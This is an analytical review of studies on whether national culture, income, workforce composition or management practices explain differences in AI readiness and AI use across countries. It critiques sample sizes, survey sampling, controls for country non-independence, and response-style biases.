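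In *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023) found that shared ancestry, estimated from how closely countries' languages are related, accounted for a substantial part of the differences in individualism. Both ancestry and geography helped to account for differences in GDP per head. They did not examine AI readiness, but ancestry and geography probably help to account for it too, since it depends so much on economic development.

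They then created artificial data for 236 nations in which two characteristics each clustered among related or neighbouring countries but had no effect on each other. An ordinary regression should find a false relationship about 5% of the time. When the clustering was strong, the rate was up to 77% for clustering among neighbours and 36% for clustering among countries with shared ancestry.

The usual remedies did not work well. Comparing countries only with others on the same continent still gave false positives 35% of the time when neighbours were very similar, and it barely reduced the false positives caused by shared ancestry. Statistical models that used the actual distances between countries and between their languages worked better, removing the excess false positives due to ancestry and lowering the rate due to geography to 23%, which is still far too high.

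Most researchers don't allow for the relatedness of countries. Claessens and colleagues reviewed 50 highly cited articles on cultural values and found that only 8% contained even one analysis that did. They also reanalysed 12 published correlations, accounting for geography and ancestry. Two of the six correlations involving values and four of the six involving economic development were then compatible with no relationship. They caution that they tested mainly the simplest version of each result, so they did not refute the original articles.

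Komatsu and colleagues included no such control, so their p-values are probably too small. Their correlations may still be right, and the association between individualism and readiness is strong enough that it might survive the control, as several other associations did.

Some researchers object to making these controls routine. *Non-Independence of Nations* (2025) used simulations to show that a control can remove bias, but can also do nothing, make an estimate less precise or introduce a new bias. It recommends first deciding how the countries came to be similar. Claessens and colleagues replied in *Controls for non-independence should reflect the data-generating process* that the common methods had failed in plausible situations, whether or not anyone had a better alternative. As the title suggests, they agree that the right control depends on the process that made countries alike.

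Whether to control for shared ancestry when estimating the effect of long-term orientation depends on why East Asian countries are so well prepared for AI. Perhaps families and schools across the region passed on a respect for education and saving, which later made governments more willing to invest in technology. Controlling for shared ancestry would then remove the effect the researcher wants to measure. But if these governments copied one another's industrial policies, or benefited from having the world's main chip and electronics factories nearby, a researcher who left out the control would mistake the effects of trade and imitation for effects of the countries' values.

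## Does culture predict actual AI use better than income or management?

Readiness scores do not measure how many people use AI. The results of studies that compare culture with actual AI use conflict with the readiness research and sometimes with one another, partly because the studies cover different groups of people and count users differently.

### ChatGPT use in 21 countries

Komatsu and colleagues found that individualist countries were better prepared for AI, but *Negative relationship between cultural individualism and ChatGPT usage* found that collectivist countries used ChatGPT more. Its author, the University of Lodz sociologist Żulicki, compared Hofstede's dimensions with ChatGPT use in 21 countries, as reported in a survey from late 2023. Kenya, Pakistan and India were among the countries with the highest use. Individualism was the only dimension significantly related to use.

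With a sample of only 21 countries, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.43 to be significant, or about 0.56 after a correction for testing six dimensions. Even a correlation of −0.5 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from −0.09 to −0.77. If the true correlation were −0.3, a study of this size would produce a significant result only about a quarter of the time, and that result would exaggerate the correlation because it would have to be −0.43 or stronger.

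If the relationship is real, it need not contradict the readiness result, because people can use a free chatbot even if their government is poorly prepared for AI. Age may also matter, because Kenya, Pakistan and India have much younger populations than Europe or Japan, and young people use AI more. In a survey of the United States and six European countries, *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that workers aged 45 or under were 14 percentage points more likely to use AI than older workers.

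The choice of individualism scores could also affect the result. Komatsu and colleagues used Hofstede's 2015 file, while Żulicki cites The Culture Factor's comparison tool, dated 2023, the year the company replaced its individualism scores. In the 2015 file, India (48) is slightly more individualist than Japan (46), so heavy use in India and light use in Japan would not support the finding. Japan's revised score is 62, which makes its light use consistent with the finding.

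The survey may also have reached unrepresentative people in poorer countries. International surveys often recruit respondents online, and where few people are online, those who are tend to be younger, richer and better educated than the rest of the population. Suppose 60% of respondents in one country use ChatGPT but only 30% of the population is online, while in another country 25% of respondents use it and 95% of the population is online. If nobody offline uses ChatGPT, then 18% of the first country's population uses it, compared with 24% of the second's.

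Microsoft's figures cover whole populations and do not show higher AI use in poorer countries. In early 2026, AI use was lower in the Global South than in the North, even among people who were online. But these figures are a weak check on the African results. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), Microsoft assigns the regional average to countries with too little data, so several countries in Sub-Saharan Africa have identical values. A regression that treated these values as separate observations would count one estimate several times.

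The Bass model gives little support to Żulicki's view that imitation explains a lead so soon after ChatGPT's release. The pattern may also have been temporary. The five countries with the highest use in Microsoft's data for early 2026 include Singapore, which scores 20 on individualism, and France, which scores 71. Because Microsoft measured use differently, we can't tell whether the relationship weakened after 2023 or was never as strong as the survey suggested. Age and sampling seem more likely explanations than imitation, since both would raise reported use in the countries that came out highest.

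### Firms in 31 European countries

Research on firms comes closer to what the theory predicts. In *Why Do Enterprises Adopt AI?* (2026), Oana-Roxana Radu, a doctoral student at Ovidius University in Romania, tested whether government AI readiness, uncertainty avoidance and long-term orientation predicted the share of firms using AI in 31 European countries in 2025. The average share was 20%. She also included an interaction to test whether the effect of readiness depends on uncertainty avoidance. The coefficients in this table show how many standard deviations AI use changes when a predictor rises by one standard deviation.

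| Predictor | Correlation with firms' AI use | Coefficient in the full model | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI readiness | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.006 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | −0.49 | −0.18 | 0.285 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.161 |
| Readiness × uncertainty avoidance | −0.29 | −0.29 | 0.055 |

On its own, uncertainty avoidance has a clear negative correlation with firms' AI use. Its coefficient is no longer significant in the full model, but it may still have an effect. In the full model, a one-standard-deviation increase in uncertainty avoidance is associated with a 1.8 percentage point decrease in the share of firms using AI, with a 95% confidence interval from a decrease of about 5 points to an increase of nearly 2. Countries with high uncertainty avoidance also tend to have low long-term orientation and less prepared governments, so 31 countries are too few to separate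 the three factors precisely.

The coefficient for uncertainty avoidance is also easy to misread, because in a model with an interaction it applies only to a country with average readiness. Putting values one standard deviation above and below average into Radu's equation, with long-term orientation at its average, gives these predictions for the share of firms using AI:

| | Low readiness | High readiness |
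|---|---|---|
| Low uncertainty avoidance | 12.7% | 28.9% |
| High uncertainty avoidance | 16.0% | 18.3% |

A well-prepared government is associated with 16 points more AI use in countries where people tolerate uncertainty, but only 2 points more where they do not. Radu concludes that public policy works less well in uncertainty-avoiding societies. This is plausible, because a subsidy or a data centre won't help a firm whose managers are unwilling to experiment. But the difference between the two associations narrowly misses statistical significance, and the sample is so small that a different result in one or two countries could put it on either side of the threshold.

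Radu did not control for income, which she lists among the variables that future studies should add. This matters because firms in richer European countries are more likely to use AI, as Bick and colleagues show with the same Eurostat survey, and some of the richest countries, including Denmark and Sweden, also have low uncertainty avoidance. Her example is Sweden and Poland, whose governments are about equally prepared but whose firms use AI at very different rates. She suggests that Poland's higher uncertainty avoidance may explain the difference, but income or management could also explain it. Sweden is much richer, and Poland's firms do poorly in an international survey of management quality, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Why Does AI Adoption Differ So Much across Countries?* (2026).

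### Individuals' use and uncertainty avoidance

The pattern found among European firms seems to disappear among individuals. This table shows Microsoft's estimates for the first quarter of 2026 next to Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance scores from 2015.

| Country | Uncertainty avoidance | Share of people aged 15–64 using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 8 | 63.4% |
| Denmark | 23 | 31.2% |
| Ireland | 35 | 48.4% |
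| United States | 46 | 31.3% |
| Norway | 50 | 48.6% |
| Germany | 65 | 31.1% |
| South Korea | 85 | 37.1% |
| France | 86 | 47.8% |
| Spain | 86 | 44.2% |
| Poland | 93 | 31.0% |

Danes and Americans use chatbots much less than the French and Spanish do, which is the opposite of what we would expect if fear of the unknown kept people away from them. Income doesn't explain the gap either, since Denmark and the United States are richer than France and Spain. The gap persists in the newest data. Rakt (2026), in *La France vient de progresser sur le classement mondial de l'IA*, reports that France rose to fourth place in a global AI ranking in the second quarter, while the United States stayed in 21st, according to IT之家.

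Of the 25 countries that Microsoft ranks highest for AI use, all but the United Arab Emirates and Qatar have their own uncertainty avoidance score in Hofstede's file. Across these 23 countries, the correlation between uncertainty avoidance and AI use is −0.40, just short of the 0.41 needed for significance. Without Singapore, a small, rich city-state whose government promotes AI heavily, the correlation weakens to −0.12, so almost all of the apparent relationship comes from one country. However, all 23 countries have high AI use, and a fuller list might show a stronger relationship.

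Singapore's lead is unlikely to be an error in Microsoft's method. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* used web traffic estimates to count visitors to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and found that 63% of Singapore's population used them in January 2026, more than in any other country it compared. However, that measure depends on one company's estimates and misses AI built into other software.

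Denmark ranks only 22nd in Microsoft's list but led the European Union in Eurostat's 2024 data on firms. In the 2025 survey, only Denmark, Finland and Sweden had more than 35% of firms using AI, and the share was much lower in France and southern Europe, according to Bick and colleagues.

Shane's research suggests that uncertainty avoidance affects managers more than individuals, which would explain the contrast, but surveys of individual workers do not fit that explanation. Bick and colleagues surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries, about 5,000 per country in mid-2025 and about 3,000 per country in early 2026. In the second round, 43% of American workers used generative AI in their jobs, compared with 36% in Britain and 26% in Italy, the highest and lowest rates among the European countries surveyed. France was among the three lowest, although Microsoft's figures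 put it far ahead of the United States.

The conflict is mainly between Microsoft's computer records and the surveys, and only partly between work and personal use or between individuals and firms. Demirer (2026) points out in *Discussion of "Mind the Gap"* that Americans in the same survey also led in personal use, at 61% compared with 43% to 55% in the European countries. Across the seven countries, work and personal use had a correlation of 0.91. Eurostat's household survey also agrees fairly well with its survey of firms, with a correlation of 0.73 between workers' and firms' use in 33 countries.

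It is unclear which estimate for France is right. Microsoft includes students and people without jobs, whom Bick and colleagues left out, but these groups would have to use AI far more than French workers do to close the gap. Microsoft's adjustment for people who refuse to share data can't explain the gap, because it moves estimates towards the world average and would lower a high French figure. Surveys can also be wrong, because some people forget that they used a chatbot and others don't realise that a product contains AI.

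If the worker surveys are right, uncertainty avoidance predicts AI use much better. Of the seven countries, Germany, France and Italy had the least AI use at work and the highest uncertainty avoidance. If the two were unrelated, the chance of such a match would be 1 in 35. That is notable, although one match like this is easy to find after looking at several cultural dimensions. The seven countries also differ in other ways that Bick and colleagues measured directly.

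### Income

Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the chatbot Claude, has another source of records. It analysed a million conversations from one week in November 2025 and calculated an index for each country:

usage index = country's share of Claude use / country's share of the working-age population

An index of 1 means that a country uses Claude as much as would be expected from its population. Denmark's index is 2.1, which is roughly in line with Microsoft's data, where the Danish rate is about 1.75 times the world average.

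Anthropic found that income per person predicts a country's Claude use per person well. A country with 1% more GDP per person has about 0.7% more use. This compounds over larger differences, so a country twice as rich would have about 1.6 times the use (2 to the power of 0.7), and one ten times as rich about five times. Anthropic warns that income may not be the cause, since it is closely related to education and other conditions.

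Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, objected that this average hides differences between groups of countries. He split 114 countries into three equal-sized income groups and estimated the relationship within each.

| Group | Increase in Claude use for 1% more GDP per person |
|---|---|
| Low income | 0.76% |
| Middle income | 0.44% |
| High income | 0.63% |
| All countries | 0.69% |

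In the middle group, which runs from South Africa to Poland, income accounted for only about 17% of the variation in Claude use. A companion post, *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026), concludes that the relationship between income and use "largely evaporates" there, and suggests that education, internet connections, language, regulation and the structure of business may matter more than income.

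The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. In the middle group, Claude use rises by 0.44% for each 1% increase in income. This is less than the worldwide estimate of 0.69%, but it still implies that Poland, with about four times South Africa's income, would have nearly twice its Claude use. Income explains 17% of the variation across the group's 38 countries, which is statistically significant. The figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.11% to 0.77% for the 0.44% estimate, which includes the worldwide estimate.

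Some of the fall to 17% would have happened even if income mattered equally everywhere. If income explained 70% of the variation worldwide and the middle group covered a third of the full range of incomes, the variation due to income would be a ninth as large within that group. If the variation due to everything else stayed the same, income would explain only about 21% of the variation within the group.

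Strauss is right, though, that income leaves a lot unexplained within each group. Among rich countries, Israel uses Claude about three times as much as its income predicts, while the Gulf states use it less than predicted. He suggests that culture, language and policy probably explain these differences, but he did not test this. Data from one product can also mislead. The United Arab Emirates has the highest AI use in the world in Microsoft's data, so people there may prefer ChatGPT or another competitor to Claude.

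A fair test of culture would therefore compare countries with similar incomes and count use of all the main AI products. If uncertainty avoidance or individualism could predict which countries use more AI than expected for their income, culture would help explain AI use beyond what income explains.

In Anthropic's data, income predicts Claude use less clearly across American states than across countries. The share of workers in computer and mathematical jobs is a better predictor across states, accounting for nearly two-thirds of the variation. States share a national government and, for the most part, a language. If the mix of jobs matters so much among them, it probably matters among countries too.

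### Workforce and employer encouragement

Bick and colleagues examined how much of the gap in AI use between American and European workers comes from differences in who the workers are and where they work. AI tools cost about the same in all seven countries, so price could not explain the gap. University-educated workers were 25 percentage points more likely to use AI than others, and people in computing jobs and large workplaces also used it more. These patterns were similar in every country. If Europe has fewer such workers, it will use AI less overall, even if each type of worker uses it as much as in the United States.

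The researchers used the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which splits a gap between two groups into a part due to differences in their composition and a remainder. For example, one could use it to compare the United States and an imaginary country with only two types of job.

| | United States | Imaginary country |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in office jobs | 60% | 40% |
| AI use in office jobs | 60% | 50% |
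| AI use in other jobs | 20% | 15% |
| AI use overall | 44% | 29% |

The gap is 15 points. To find how much of it comes from the mix of jobs, the researcher keeps the imaginary country's mix but gives its workers the American rates of use. Overall use is then 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 20 = 36%. The difference in jobs therefore explains 8 of the 15 points (44 − 36). The other 7 points (36 − 29) remain because people in the same type of job use AI less. In general:

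gap = (country's mix − US mix) × US rates + country's mix × (country's rates − US rates)

The paper's formula uses the US mix in the second part, but the two parts add up to the gap only if the second part uses the other country's mix, as it does here. Instead of two job types, Bick and colleagues used age, sex, education, occupation, industry and firm size, and they estimated the rates with a regression for each country.

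The gap in AI use between the United States and the six European countries averaged 10.9 points. Differences in workforce composition explained 6.1 points, or about 55%. Industry, occupation and firm size accounted for two-thirds of the explained part, and age, sex and education for the rest. Composition explained all of Sweden's gap but none of Britain's, where workers would use AI even less if they had the American mix of jobs and education.

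An average of nearly 5 points remained unexplained. This remainder covers everything left out of the decomposition, so it could reflect national values. But when Bick and colleagues added workers' answers about whether their employer encouraged them to use AI, almost all of it disappeared. Composition and encouragement together explained more than 95% of the gap in five of the six countries, and 67% in Britain. Encouragement alone accounted for 80% of the average gap.

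Encouragement has so much effect on the result because it strongly predicts AI use and is more common in the United States. Among workers whose employers provided no AI tools or training, 47% of those who were encouraged used AI, compared with 10% of those who were not. In the United States, 42% of workers received both encouragement and tools, compared with 17% in France and 16% in Italy. Training made no difference once the researchers accounted for encouragement and tools.

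These results do not show that encouragement causes the use. Employers may encourage AI because their staff already use it, or because it is especially useful in their work. People who use AI may also be more likely to notice or remember management encouraging it. If so, encouragement would be partly a result of the gap that it seems to explain.

Encouragement is also an immediate cause, if it is a cause at all. Even if American workers use AI more because their managers encourage it, that doesn't explain why American managers encourage it more often. European managers may be more cautious about the unknown, in which case encouragement would be one of the ways that uncertainty avoidance affects AI use. Adding encouragement to the decomposition would then hide this effect of culture in the explained part.

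### Management and culture

Bick and colleagues suggest instead that better-managed firms encourage AI use. They compared firms' AI use with scores from the World Management Survey, in which researchers interview managers about how their firms are run. The correlation was 0.81 across eight countries for AI use of any kind, and 0.83 across nine countries, including the United States, for AI used to produce goods or services.

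Those correlations are stronger than Radu's −0.49 for uncertainty avoidance, but they do not show that management predicts AI use better than culture does. With only eight countries, the true correlation for management could be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.96, which overlaps heavily in strength with the range of −0.17 to −0.72 for Radu's 31 countries. The management scores also come from manufacturing firms in 2013 and 2014, and neither study included the other's main predictor. A fair comparison would need both predictors in the same equation for the same countries.

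The evidence for management is much better within countries. In a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics, 20% of the best-managed tenth of firms used AI, compared with 2% of the worst-managed tenth. The relationship remained after statisticians controlled for firms' age, size, industry and region. National culture can't explain a difference between British firms, so management seems to matter for reasons other than culture, although good managers may also tend to run firms that have more use for AI.

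In their own survey, Bick and colleagues asked workers whether their employer linked rewards to individual performance, promoted people for performance rather than length of service, and acted on consistently poor work. Workers whose employer scored one standard deviation higher on these questions were 9.6 points more likely to use AI. The relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for encouragement, tools and training. This suggests that such firms actively promote AI rather than just setting incentives and leaving workers to discover it themselves.

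These questions come close to measuring culture. Individual rewards and promotion on merit fit individualist values, while promotion by length of service fits a society that puts loyalty and group harmony first. GLOBE treats performance orientation as a dimension of culture. The United States, which has the highest individualism score in Hofstede's 2015 file, also had the highest average on this management index. A regression that includes both culture and management might therefore split the effect of one influence between two variables.

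The St. Louis Fed concludes that the gap "may not simply be an inevitable consequence of geography or culture." This is reasonable, since firms can change how they manage people faster than a country can change its values. But culture could still be one reason why management differs.

Demirer uses opinion surveys to argue more directly against culture as an explanation. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, between 36% and 53% of people in the United States and seven European countries agreed that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. In another survey, at most 35% of people in each of six countries were willing to trust AI systems. Because Americans were about as sceptical as Europeans, Demirer considers cultural attitudes unlikely to explain the gap in AI use. The surveys are good evidence against the idea that Europeans use AI less because they distrust it more, but weaker evidence against culture in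 general, because cultural values can affect what managers do without changing what the public thinks of AI.

Demirer also lists several explanations other than culture and management, including regulation. After the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect, European firms' use of information technology fell by 20% relative to American firms' use, and companies have released many AI features later in Europe. Strict rules may help explain why Europe is behind the United States, but they can't explain why Danish firms use AI so much more than French firms, because the same EU law applies to both.

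Management alone cannot easily explain the gap in personal use, because employers do not decide whether people use chatbots at home. People may carry habits home from work, but education or awareness of the tools could also contribute. About 12% of Americans in the survey by Bick and colleagues had not heard of generative AI, compared with 15% to 23% of Europeans. At work, employees' values could matter as well as managers', since Demirer cites a survey in which 78% of AI users brought their own tools.

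Multinational companies help separate some of these explanations. Earlier research on computers and software, which Bick and colleagues review, found that American-owned workplaces in Europe scored higher on management than others there and got more out of the technology. Their staff live under European laws and mostly grew up in European cultures, so management practices evidently do not depend only on the country where a firm operates. However, American companies could still be taking practices abroad that are a product of American culture.

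The same comparison would be useful for AI. If American-owned firms in France used AI as much as similar firms in the United States do, French workers' values could not be reducing AI use much. If they used it only as much as French-owned firms of the same size and industry, the reason would more likely be something about France, such as workers' values, language or laws. Researchers could also compare offices of one company that gives all its staff the same tools and encouragement. Any difference between its French and Danish offices would have to come from something other than company policy.

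To find out whether culture shapes management, researchers would need to measure managers' own values instead of giving them their country's score, and then check whether cautious managers encourage AI less than other managers in the same country and industry. Eurostat could add a few management questions to its yearly survey of firms, which already reaches 157,000 firms in 32 countries. Researchers could then test income, culture and management in one regression, although 32 countries would still be too few to separate their effects if the three are as closely related as they seem.

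## Surveys and experiments with individuals

Surveys of individuals can show whether people who hold a value act differently because of it. Inferring this from country averages would be an ecological fallacy. If people who dislike uncertainty use chatbots as much as their colleagues do, personal reluctance can't explain low AI adoption in uncertainty-avoiding countries, although those countries' laws or employers still might.

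Few studies test this directly. Many survey thousands of people but then give everyone their country's score, or simply compare two nationalities.

### Software engineers' own values

The clearest test is from June 2024, so it covers earlier AI models than today's. For *Investigating the Role of Cultural Values in Adopting Large Language Models*, Lambiase, Catolino and colleagues (2024) surveyed 188 software engineers in 13 countries, more than half of them in Britain or the United States. They measured five of Hofstede's values with a questionnaire designed for individuals, because Hofstede's own is valid only for comparing groups. They also asked about factors from an extended technology acceptance model, such as whether the engineers expected AI to improve their work.

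This table shows how many standard deviations the intention to use AI, or actual use, changes when a predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. An asterisk marks a significant effect, and a dash marks an effect that was not in the model.

| Predictor | Intention | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit for work | 0.46* | – |
| Habit | 0.27* | 0.38* |
| Support and resources | 0.01 | 0.17* |
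| Opinions of people who matter to them | −0.03 | – |
| Intention to use AI | – | 0.18* |
| Uncertainty avoidance | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Power distance | −0.06 | −0.12 |
| Collectivism | −0.03 | −0.10 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Masculinity | −0.04 | −0.04 |

None of the five values had a significant effect. The estimates for uncertainty avoidance were very close to zero. The 95% confidence interval for its effect on use runs from about −0.14 to 0.14, so a large effect is unlikely but a small one is still possible. A sample of 188 people gives about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2. Detecting a correlation of 0.1 as reliably would take almost 800 people.

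Values could also change how much other factors matter. For example, collectivist engineers might care more about what their colleagues think. The researchers tested 14 such interactions, and none was significant. The estimated interaction between collectivism and other people's opinions was 0.07, so approval from others would raise intention by 0.04 for an engineer one standard deviation above average in collectivism and lower it by 0.11 for one equally far below. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but it could easily be due to chance.

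The model held expectations and habits constant, so it could miss the effect of a cultural value that works through them. Lambiase and colleagues also published ratios that approximate the size of the correlations between their measures, but not their direction. For uncertainty avoidance, the ratios were only 0.05 with expected benefit and 0.03 with use, so any indirect effect is probably small. For power distance, they were 0.26 and 0.20. Since its effects in the table are negative, engineers who accept hierarchy may expect less from AI and use it less. That would fit the usual prediction for countries, whereas the older meta-analysis linked power distance to a slightly stronger intention to use technology.

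A more serious problem is that the researchers sought engineers who already had some experience of using AI at work, which left out anyone whose caution had kept them from trying it. The measures were also weak. After dropping questions that performed badly, the researchers had only two of the original five on uncertainty avoidance and two of six on long-term orientation. Answers to the two questions on long-term orientation agreed poorly (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.51), and such noise makes real effects look smaller.

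*Cultural Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Cummings-Koether, Durner and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 21 people of nine nationalities and concluded that cultural factors, particularly language and age, significantly affected adoption. The survey can't settle whether national culture affects AI adoption, because five of the nationalities had only one respondent each and age is not a cultural value.

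### Managers in tight and loose cultures

Managers may be a better group to study, because they decide which tools other people get. In *Reliance on AI in Augmented Strategic Decision-Making*, Cerar, Minbaeva and Nell (2026) examined how far 172 managers in seven countries relied on an AI tool's advice when making a strategic decision. It was a vignette study, so the managers read about an invented situation and reported what they would do.

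Managers from tighter cultures, which have stricter norms, relied on AI more, and government endorsement of AI increased their reliance further. The researchers argue that people in tight cultures internalise rules and norms that come from above, so an official endorsement carries more weight.

This somewhat supports the idea that AI can spread quickly through a hierarchy once leaders approve of it. It also fits poorly with the view that rule-bound societies are slow to accept new technology. Strict norms may discourage people from experimenting on their own but encourage them to follow advice that seems to have official backing.

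However, tightness describes a society, so the 172 managers provide only seven cultures to compare, with about 25 people from each. Across the seven national averages, the correlation between tightness and reliance would have to be about 0.75 to be statistically significant. The countries also differ in income, industry and experience with AI, and no experiment can randomly assign managers to a culture. But an experiment can randomly vary whether managers read that their government endorses AI, which helps separate the effect of endorsement from that of the subsidies and training that often come with it.

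Copenhagen Business School's *Why do managers across countries differ in their reliance on AI?* presents the findings as a reason why AI "is not used in the same way everywhere". But relying on AI advice in an invented case is different from buying an AI system or using it every week. Relying heavily on AI isn't necessarily good judgement either, because a manager who does so will also follow it when it is wrong.

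### Fear, risk and the demand for regulation

If uncertainty avoidance leads governments to regulate AI, people in uncertainty-avoiding countries should want more regulation. *Government regulation or industry self-regulation of AI?* (Wilczek, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Eder, 2024) tested this with survey answers from 7,855 members of the public in ten European countries, collected in November 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release. It assigned each person their country's uncertainty avoidance score from Hofstede's 2015 dataset.

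The simple correlations were small and went against the prediction. People in countries with higher uncertainty avoidance were less likely to say that AI needed public policy intervention (−0.14) and more likely to say that industry could deal with ethical problems itself (0.10). Only the link with self-regulation remained after controls for age, education, politics and other factors.

The researchers nevertheless found an indirect link between uncertainty avoidance and support for regulation. In countries with higher uncertainty avoidance, people were more likely to worry that there would be nobody to complain to if AI caused problems, and people with this worry were more likely to want government intervention. But the published coefficients imply that a country 20 points higher in uncertainty avoidance would have only about half a percentage point more support for intervention through this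 link. This is the product of two differences: such a country would have about 7 percentage points more people with the worry, and support is about 8 points higher among those people.

Even that estimate is fragile, despite the thousands of respondents, because it depends on only four pairs of countries. The researchers controlled for five types of media system, each containing two of the ten countries, so the effect of uncertainty avoidance is estimated entirely from differences within pairs, such as Poland (which scores 93) and the Czech Republic (74). The fifth pair, Britain and Ireland, contributes nothing because both countries score 35.

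*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe et al., 2024) surveyed 52 people in Germany and 60 in China about possible developments in AI over the next decade. Each participant rated 15 scenarios, drawn at random from 71, for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. The German participants were generally more cautious, while the Chinese participants were more optimistic about AI's benefits for society.

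The researchers then estimated how strongly perceived risk and benefit were related to a scenario's overall value. All the figures are in standard deviations.

| | Effect of higher risk | Effect of higher benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | −0.34 | 0.72 |
| China | −0.46 | 0.48 |

The negative estimate for risk was larger for the Chinese than for the Germans, which suggests that the Germans' caution did not come from giving risk more weight. For a scenario one standard deviation above average in both risk and benefit, the estimates imply a rise in value of 0.38 in Germany and almost none in China. The Germans may have been more critical because they saw more risks or fewer benefits.

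Brauner and colleagues also describe an earlier comparison by Sindermann and others, in which Chinese participants accepted AI more than Germans did but the two groups did not differ in their fear of it. This is a problem for explanations based on uncertainty avoidance, which assume that fear of the unknown makes people hold back. Chinese optimism may also come from news coverage, which is more favourable to AI in China than in Germany. Brauner and colleagues used convenience samples, so their results may not apply to either country as a whole.

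### Enthusiastic and worried countries

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found a consistent difference between emerging and advanced economies.

| Share of respondents who | Emerging economies | Advanced economies |
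|---|---|---|
| Trust AI systems | 57% | 39% |
| Accept the use of AI | 84% | 65% |
| Use AI regularly | 80% | 58% |
| Say they can use AI effectively | 74% | 51% |
| Have had AI training or education | 50% | 32% |

Microsoft's figures for use show the opposite pattern, with much higher use in the Global North. The two sources define use and group countries differently, but sampling probably explains much of the difference. Gillespie and colleagues surveyed online panels between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, so their samples in poorer countries, like those of the 2023 survey of ChatGPT use, may include too many young and well-educated people.

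In their own results, younger people, university graduates and people with higher incomes reported more trust in AI and more use of it. Higher income therefore seems to go with more trust among individuals but less trust when countries are compared. If the panels in emerging economies contained too many well-off graduates, part of the gap between the two groups of countries would come from the makeup of the samples.

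Other surveys find similar regional differences. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which draws on several of them, describes Southeast Asian countries as consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it, and North America and Europe as more sceptical. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 32 countries for *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* and found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America.

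It is hard to tell whether this division follows culture or income, because poorer countries are often more collectivist. Uncertainty avoidance, at least, does not explain it well. In 2025, Pew Research Center asked people whether they were more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. About half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned, even though these countries score 46 and 75 on Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance index. In South Korea, which scores 85, only 16% were more concerned.

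Income does not fully explain Pew's results either. Brazil is much poorer than South Korea, but about half of Brazilians were mainly concerned. An older survey of more than 10,000 people in eight countries, which Brauner and colleagues summarise, found mostly excitement in Brazil, India and Nigeria and mostly worry in the United States, Canada and Australia. Brazilians may have become more worried since then, or the results may differ because the surveys asked different questions.

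Expectations about the economy are another possible explanation. If people's lives have improved quickly while technology was changing, they have a reason to expect good things from AI. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that, in its 2025 survey of 30 countries, excitement about AI seemed to be tied to people's economic outlook. But outlook is not the same as growth, and a cheerful respondent may give positive answers about both AI and the economy. Comparing answers about AI with actual economic growth over the previous ten or twenty years would be a better test.

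The most relevant evidence on culture comes from a survey of 20 countries that S. Wang published in 2025, which included Hofstede's dimensions. According to Brauner and colleagues, respondents' views of AI depended mainly on their social background. Men, younger people and the better educated were more positive. Countries with many young people would therefore show more positive views of AI even if their values had no effect.

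Attitudes are also a poor guide to behaviour. In the study by Gillespie and colleagues, 54% of people were wary of trusting AI, but 66% used it regularly. Respondents had more confidence in AI's technical ability than in its safety or its effect on society, so someone could distrust AI in general and still find it useful for writing emails. People in a country may therefore worry about AI and still use it a lot.

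### Whether people's answers are comparable

All these comparisons depend on the same answer meaning the same thing everywhere. One reason it might not is response style, a person's habit of using a scale in a particular way whatever the question. Some people agree with almost anything, and others avoid the ends of the scale. These habits vary between countries. Japanese respondents, for example, tend to choose middle options more often than Latin Americans do.

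Suppose 40% of people in each of two countries lean towards trusting AI. In one country, all of them choose "agree". In the other, a quarter of them choose "neither agree nor disagree" because they dislike sounding too definite. The survey will show 40% trust in the first country and 30% in the second, although people's views are the same.

South Korea's result in the Pew survey could partly reflect such a habit. Concern was lower there than in any other country surveyed, but no more than three in ten adults in any country were mainly excited. At least 54% of South Koreans must therefore have said they were equally excited and concerned or given no clear answer.

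Survey results also depend on the form of the question. Pew asked people to weigh excitement against concern. Ipsos measured excitement and nervousness separately, and found that on average 52% of people were excited about products that use AI and 53% were nervous. Some people must have been both, since the two figures add up to more than 100%. Brazil can therefore look worried in one survey while Latin America looks excited in the other.

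Response style can also distort the relationship between values and attitudes. Suppose that a general tendency to agree accounts for a share s of the variation in answers about both uncertainty and AI, and is unrelated to people's real views. Then:

observed correlation = (1 − s) × real correlation + s

If s is 0.2 and the real views are unrelated, the survey will show a false correlation of 0.2. With the same s, if the real correlation between disliking uncertainty and liking AI is −0.25, the survey will show no relationship. This could have hidden an effect of uncertainty avoidance on the software engineers' expectations, because they answered both sets of questions on agreement scales. It explains less convincingly why uncertainty avoidance was not linked to their use of AI, which they reported on a frequency scale.

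Translation causes a different problem. *User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries* (Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues, 2026) used back-translation, in which one person translates the questions and another translates them back for comparison with the original. This catches outright mistakes but can miss differences in meaning. Japanese, for instance, has two common words for trust, one closer to credit earned through a good record and the other to a willingness to depend on someone. Either could be translated back as "trust".

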